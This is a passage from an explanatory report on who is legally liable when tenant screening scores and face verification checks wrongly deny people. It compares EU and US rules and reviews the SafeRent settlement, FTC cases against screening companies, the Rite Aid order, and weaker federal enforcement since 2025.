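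Under the European test, the scoring company would probably be responsible for the denials by the landlord who rejected all 100 applicants, but probably not for those by the landlord who accepted 40. This test fits what happens to applicants better than the American rule does. It is awkward for the company, though, because the same score could legally count as a decision or only as information, depending on how closely each client follows it, which the company may not know.

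The European test also leaves difficult questions of fact. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was far from obvious that a SCHUFA score could be a decision, and that the EU court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the lender's refusal of OQ's application, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

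A product like CrimSAFE would also be harder to classify than a SCHUFA score, because the landlord sets the criteria and the software applies them. A European court might well treat the landlord as making the automated decision. The landlord would then owe the applicant an explanation, and probably could not avoid that duty by saying it trusted its supplier.

### Which American rules still apply?

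Federal agencies have withdrawn or proposed to withdraw several rules and guidance documents since 2025, but the main statutes remain in place.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who can enforce it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable procedures for accurate reports (FCRA) | Screening company | The renter, the CFPB and the FTC | In force, but the CFPB has withdrawn its opinion on name-only matching |
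| Denial notice (FCRA) | Landlord | Government agencies only, in most courts | In force |
| No unjustified disparate impact in housing (FHA) | Whoever directly causes the denial, usually the landlord | The renter, HUD and the Justice Department | In force, but HUD proposes to remove its regulation |
| No discrimination by recipients of federal money (Title VI of the Civil Rights Act) | State agencies, housing authorities and others | Individuals, for intentional discrimination only, and federal agencies | The Justice Department has removed disparate impact from its rules, and HUD proposes to do so |

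The FCRA's duty of accuracy doesn't depend on the CFPB's 2021 opinion against name-only matching. The bureau's director at the time said that courts had repeatedly reached the same conclusion as the opinion (CFPB, 2021).

The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025 along with 66 other documents. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) explains that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, since the bureau was still reviewing which documents to keep. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* adds that the bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice.

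Anna Miller could therefore still sue the company that put Amy Miller's eviction judgment on her report. She would have to show that its matching procedure was unreasonable, since one wrong record doesn't prove a violation. Searching for "A Miller" without a date of birth would be a good example, and she could rely on the earlier court rulings. But she could no longer point to a current CFPB position, and the company has less reason to fear that the bureau will act.

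Disparate impact claims are in a similar position. They rest on the FHA itself, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, and HUD's regulation codifies the test that courts use. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects, because removing the regulation is unlikely to ease their burdens much. Despite the article's title, HUD had only proposed the change and does not appear to have adopted it since.

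Removing the regulation would probably make outcomes less uniform. The Second Circuit took its three-step test from HUD's regulation and noted that appeals courts already disagree about how strict the proof of causation must be. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reads the 2015 ruling as more demanding than HUD's test. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that courts would have to decide without agency guidance when claims are viable.

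Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a mortgage lender's case from the Second Circuit that raised some of these issues. The denial left the Second Circuit's ruling on disparate impact in place but did not endorse it.

In August, HUD extended its proposal to the rules for organisations that receive its funding. It argues that disparate impact liability pushes these organisations to avoid unequal outcomes by considering race, which the Constitution generally forbids. This objection is serious when a landlord can comply only by balancing the number of tenants from each group. It applies much less when a landlord stops counting dismissed charges for all applicants because they predict nothing. The landlord may need figures on race to discover the problem, but can fix it with a race-neutral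 rule.

Enforcement has probably weakened more than the law. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that federal officials have decided to prioritise intentional discrimination and that HUD has revoked earlier fair housing guidance. In November 2025, HUD also changed the criminal screening requirements for public and subsidised housing. A renter with a disparate impact claim can expect less help from HUD than in 2023, when the government supported the Arroyos' argument that a screening company can be liable.

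State law may fill part of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, remain enforceable (NFHA, 2026). State screening rules, such as Colorado's on reusable reports and California's on eviction records, also apply whatever happens to disparate impact liability.

Consumer protection law is another way to sue a screening company. MLex's *In US tenant algorithm suits, progress in DC court* reports that a lawsuit alleging that RentGrow's services violate Washington, DC's consumer protection law can go ahead. Plaintiffs there may not have to prove that the company itself denied anyone housing. But this depends on the statute and the judge. In Connecticut, the trial judge rejected the Arroyos' claim under the state's unfair trade practices law for the same reasons as their FHA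 claim.

### Who answers for a failed face check?

The EU's AI Act leaves face verification out of its high-risk biometric systems, presumably because comparing a willing applicant with their own document threatens privacy far less than searching for a face in a crowd. That reason has little bearing on false rejections. If a selfie check wrongly rejects people with dark skin more often than other people, the act's extra duties for high-risk systems still don't apply to its operator unless the check falls into another high-risk category.

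European data protection law covers these checks. Marshalkin explains that the GDPR restricts using biometric data to identify a person uniquely, and that the EU's data protection board interprets this to include verification. An operator therefore needs explicit consent or another specific legal basis. If someone automatically loses an account or a job because of a failed check, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may also apply.

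Binding accuracy limits are rarer. Marshalkin cites the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at the EU's borders. Its face verification must have a false match rate of no more than 1 in 2,000 and a false non-match rate below 1%. These limits bind the agency that runs the system, not banks or delivery companies that check selfies.

In the United States, a state benefits office that receives federal money falls under Title VI. But since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, and evidence that software works poorly on dark skin would not normally prove intent. Federal agencies could act against unequal effects under their own regulations, but the Justice Department removed that part of its regulations in December 2025.

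Illinois gives people a stronger claim, but over consent rather than accuracy. Under its biometric privacy law, a company that extracts facial measurements without following the consent rules can owe $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Someone the software recognised correctly could collect if the company never obtained consent, but someone who had consented could not use the law to challenge a mistaken rejection.

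## What have settlements and enforcement changed?

The best-known US cases against tenant screening companies ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the reports or scores broke the law. The companies paid between $2.275 million and $15 million and promised changes, and at least one stopped a practice after learning of a government investigation. There appears to be no comparable US case about people wrongly rejected by face verification.

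### The case against SafeRent

Mary Louis sued a management company and the screening company SafeRent in May 2022, after the management company refused her appeal. Her co-plaintiffs were Monica Douglas, another Black woman with a housing voucher, and a community agency that helps low-income renters. SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, is the company that the Second Circuit cleared in 2026 in a case about a different product.

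The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800. According to the complaint, it draws on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, but not vouchers. Landlords choose the minimum score but can't see or change the weights. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent and Douglas's about 57%. Douglas eventually got her apartment because her landlord did accept appeals and an advocacy group helped her make one.

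The plaintiffs inferred the racial disparity from credit data. They argued that if the SafeRent Score relies heavily on credit history, it will reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. About 45% of Black consumers had subprime scores, compared with 18% of white consumers. The Fair Housing Act covers race but not how someone pays the rent, so the voucher claim relied on a Massachusetts ban on discrimination by source of income. Many states have no such ban.

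SafeRent replied that figures for all consumers don't show who applied for these apartments or who got them, and that landlords make the decisions. The federal judge in the case let both housing claims go ahead in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023). At that stage a judge has to assume the facts in the complaint are true. On those facts, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision, because it alone determined how the score worked. Kelley also declined to penalise the plaintiffs for not knowing the score's weights, since SafeRent kept them secret.

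The racial inference is plausible, but the lawsuit covered voucher holders, who all have low incomes, and the racial gap in credit scores may be smaller among them than among consumers in general. SafeRent's records could have helped settle the question if the case had gone further.

### What SafeRent agreed to

The two sides went to mediation in November 2023, before the formal exchange of evidence. SafeRent gave the plaintiffs' lawyers confidential documents about its models. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the court can enforce it for five years after SafeRent confirms that it has made the changes. Fortune (2024) reports that SafeRent says its scores comply with the law and that litigation is slow and expensive.

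The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) sets different rules for SafeRent's three scoring models.

| Landlord's request | What SafeRent may supply |
|---|---|
| "Affordable" model, any applicant | The underlying records, without a SafeRent Score or an accept/decline recommendation |
| "Market" or "no-credit" model, landlord certifies that the applicant has no voucher | The records, score and recommendation |
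| "Market" or "no-credit" model, no such certificate | The records only |

These terms last five years and had to start within 12 months of signing, so they will expire by about spring 2030. During that time SafeRent can't give landlords a new tenant score for voucher holders unless the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation both sides accept, has found it valid for that group. The agreement doesn't define "valid", so it's unclear whether a score would pass if it predicted missed rent among voucher holders quite well but still led landlords to reject far more Black applicants than white ones.

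The agreement also has two gaps. SafeRent doesn't have to check a landlord's certificate, so a landlord who wants the score can certify falsely, and the renter may never find out. SafeRent can also still pass on another company's credit score, such as a FICO score, if it identifies the source. A landlord who rejects everyone with a score below 620 would turn away many of the same voucher holders because of the same past debts. Those renters could sue the landlord, but would have a much weaker case against SafeRent.

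It is unclear whether the protection extends beyond Massachusetts. On Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* page, the plaintiffs' lawyers say it protects voucher holders in Massachusetts. But the practice terms don't mention any state, and read literally they apply to SafeRent's customers everywhere.

### How much each renter could receive

The $2.275 million SafeRent settlement includes $1.1 million for the lawyers, which the court awarded in full, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The remaining $1.175 million went into a fund for renters, which also paid the two named plaintiffs $10,000 each and covered administrative costs.

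SafeRent estimated that between 3,300 and 4,200 people qualified, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024). After administration costs of $110,000 to $135,000, the fund would have paid an average of about $240 to $320 each if everyone had claimed. Payments are larger when fewer people claim. In the agreement's example, 800 people share $1 million and receive $1,000 or $1,500 each. Louis's replacement apartment cost $200 a month more, so $320 would cover the difference for less than two months.

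SafeRent's estimate was rough because the company keeps no data on applicants' race or vouchers. It had to give the settlement administrator a list of more than 18,000 people whose scores had fallen below a landlord's threshold, and the administrator invited them to file claims. Without those data, a company can't routinely check its scores for unequal effects, and the settlement doesn't require SafeRent to start collecting them.

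No trial tested whether the score discriminated, whether it predicted missed rent, or whether a company that sells a score causes the denial that follows. Kelley ruled on the last question based on the allegations, and other courts don't have to follow that ruling. The Second Circuit's later decision isn't binding in Massachusetts either, but a screening company facing a similar lawsuit will cite it.

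### Three cases about wrong records

The FTC has brought three prominent cases over inaccurate tenant screening reports, the last of them with the CFPB. All three companies settled.

| Company | Allegation | Penalty | Money for renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage, 2018 | Linked some applicants to criminal records that weren't theirs | $3 million | None |
| AppFolio, 2020 | Reported records with the wrong name or birth date, repeated entries and records that were too old | $4.25 million | None |
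| TransUnion's rental screening unit, 2023 | Listed one eviction case several times, left out dismissals and included sealed cases | $4 million | $11 million |

The federal agencies did not say how many renters were affected in these cases, so nobody can calculate the payment per person. TransUnion's $11 million is enough to refund one $35 application fee to about 314,000 people.

According to Inman (2018), the RealPage case covered January 2012 to September 2017. RealPage put the cost of checking a court record by hand at $7, so its $3 million penalty would have paid for about 430,000 checks, or 6,200 a month over that period. If RealPage had more matches than that to verify, the penalty cost less than checking them all would have.

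The FTC's commissioners disagreed about AppFolio's $4.25 million penalty. Slaughter (2020), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, thought it was large enough to deter AppFolio and others but objected that the money went to the Treasury instead of renters. The legal maximum was $4,063 per violation, so the penalty equals the maximum for about 1,050 violations. AppFolio sold reports to thousands of property managers and may well have committed more violations than that.

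Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the AppFolio settlement because it valued the harm to renters at $0 (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2020). The penalty was less than 2% of AppFolio's 2019 revenue of $256 million, but about 12% of its $36 million net income. Chopra also complained that the order mostly told AppFolio to obey existing law and file general reports that might never become public. He wanted specific measurements instead, such as the rate at which renters dispute criminal records.

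The TransUnion settlement went further on both points. By then Chopra was running the CFPB, which obtained the settlement jointly with the FTC. According to the FTC, TransUnion had to pay renters and design procedures to keep its reports free of sealed cases, unresolved cases, repeated filings and any sum other than a final judgment. It also had to tell renters which outside companies had supplied their records, and post a sample denial letter that prompts landlords to share the report and explain the decision. Landlords don't have to use the letter.

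These rules would help Anna Miller as much as sealing cases at filing would. Either would raise her score to 50, but she needs 70. The TransUnion order covers strangers' records, such as Amy Miller's judgment, only through its general accuracy requirement.

### Did the companies change?

The clearest evidence of change comes from TransUnion. Until April 2021, it often reported separate steps in one eviction case as separate events, which made a renter appear to have faced several evictions. The FTC says the company acted to change this only after learning of the investigation. The court order came on 18 October 2023, according to CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*, so this is good evidence that an investigation can change a company's behaviour well before a court order.

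A penalty's effect on other companies' behaviour is less clear. In December 2020 the FTC announced the AppFolio settlement, which covered repeated entries, and TransUnion was still repeating entries the following spring. RentGrow's proposed $2.25 million settlement in July 2026 involved an undisclosed outside database, although in 2023 TransUnion had settled a similar charge about naming its suppliers. But companies that fixed their procedures after reading about these cases would not appear in enforcement records, so the cases make deterrence look weaker than it is.

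AppFolio's case could support either view. The company admitted no wrongdoing. According to AppFolio (2020), the allegations cover conduct only until around April 2019, when it changed its main supplier of public records. The change came six months after the RealPage settlement, but AppFolio also settled a class action over related conduct that year. Any of these pressures, or ordinary business reasons, could explain the switch.

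None of the settlements produced a public before-and-after measurement of errors. An independent auditor could have checked 1,000 eviction entries from TransUnion's reports before the new procedures, and 1,000 from afterwards, against the court files. Samples of that size would easily show a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10%.

### The Rite Aid order

The US face recognition case closest to automated identity checks is the FTC's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, settled in December 2023. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow customers, search them or call the police. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones.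 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

Rite Aid's system used one-to-many identification, which compares each face with a whole list. Suppose the list has 10,000 faces and the software falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs. If the comparisons are independent, a customer who isn't on the list has about a 10% chance of matching somebody. Face verification with the same software makes only one comparison, so the chance of a false match would be 1 in 100,000. Shoppers are harmed by false matches, but the error that harms benefit applicants is a false non-match, in which the software fails to recognize them.

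The order therefore applies to identity checks only by analogy. The FTC reasoned that Rite Aid acted unfairly by using the software without testing its accuracy, controlling image quality, training staff or considering the risks to particular groups. An identity check vendor that rejects genuine people without measuring how often could face a similar argument. However, the law behind the Rite Aid case doesn't let the FTC act against banks, and the agency doesn't normally police government offices, so it can do little about two of the main users of identity checks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now constrains hardly anyone.

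### Who enforces the law now?

The CFPB has brought far fewer enforcement cases since 2025. In February of that year, new leadership halted most of the agency's work and dropped many pending lawsuits. In April it told staff to concentrate on banks and on fraud with identifiable victims, and to leave more to the states. Leaving more to the states may avoid duplicate investigations, but the new priorities fit tenant screening poorly, because screening companies are not banks and renters often don't know they are victims when they never receive a notice.

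In 2026 the CFPB also decided to stop publishing complaint narratives, in which people describe in their own words what went wrong. From a category such as "incorrect information" alone, a researcher can't tell whether the record was a stranger's, out of date or missing its outcome. The narratives do have limits, since they are unverified and one-sided, and a company can't easily answer them in public. The bureau has also changed how it takes in complaints, so a drop in complaints would be weak evidence that reports have improved.

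The FTC is still active, as the RentGrow settlement shows, and it shares responsibility for the TransUnion order. State attorneys general can also sue under the FCRA on behalf of their residents. In September 2026, 14 of them issued guidance telling companies that civil rights law still applies, but it won't change much unless some of the attorneys general go to court.

Private lawsuits cover part of the gap. A renter who proves a wilful FCRA violation can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The fees matter more than the damages because few lawyers would take a $1,000 case without them. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, someone whose false record never reached a third party generally can't recover damages in federal court. Anna could sue after a landlord received a report listing Amy Miller's judgment, but probably not if she found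 the error in her own file before any landlord saw it.

The consumer protection lawsuit against RentGrow in Washington, DC, can go ahead, but Kelley dismissed the similar claim against SafeRent because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as unfair under Massachusetts law. If the DC plaintiffs win, advocates in states with similar laws will have a model.

### Do lawsuits make screening worse?

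CDIA, the reporting companies' trade association, warned that the SafeRent lawsuit had implications for tenant screening and potentially for credit scoring in general. If companies stop selling scores for fear of lawsuits, landlords might use cruder rules, such as rejecting everyone with an eviction filing, and small landlords might demand higher incomes. Higher legal costs could also raise application fees.

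The settlements alone are too small to raise application fees much, which also makes them a weak deterrent. The four settlements with RealPage, AppFolio, TransUnion and SafeRent, together with RentGrow's proposed one, total about $27 million over roughly eight years. If landlords order 10 million reports a year, that is about 33 cents a report, while application fees are commonly $35 or more. This estimate leaves out legal defence and the many other private lawsuits, which could easily cost more than these settlements.

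The concern about cruder screening is harder to dismiss, since many landlords in So's experiment had a blanket policy on evictions. Yet landlords who saw full records without a score accepted more applicants with records than landlords who saw a score. The SafeRent settlement makes roughly the same change for voucher holders, so it may well help them. But the applicants in So's experiment were invented and had fair credit, whereas many voucher holders have poor credit, which landlords can still see.
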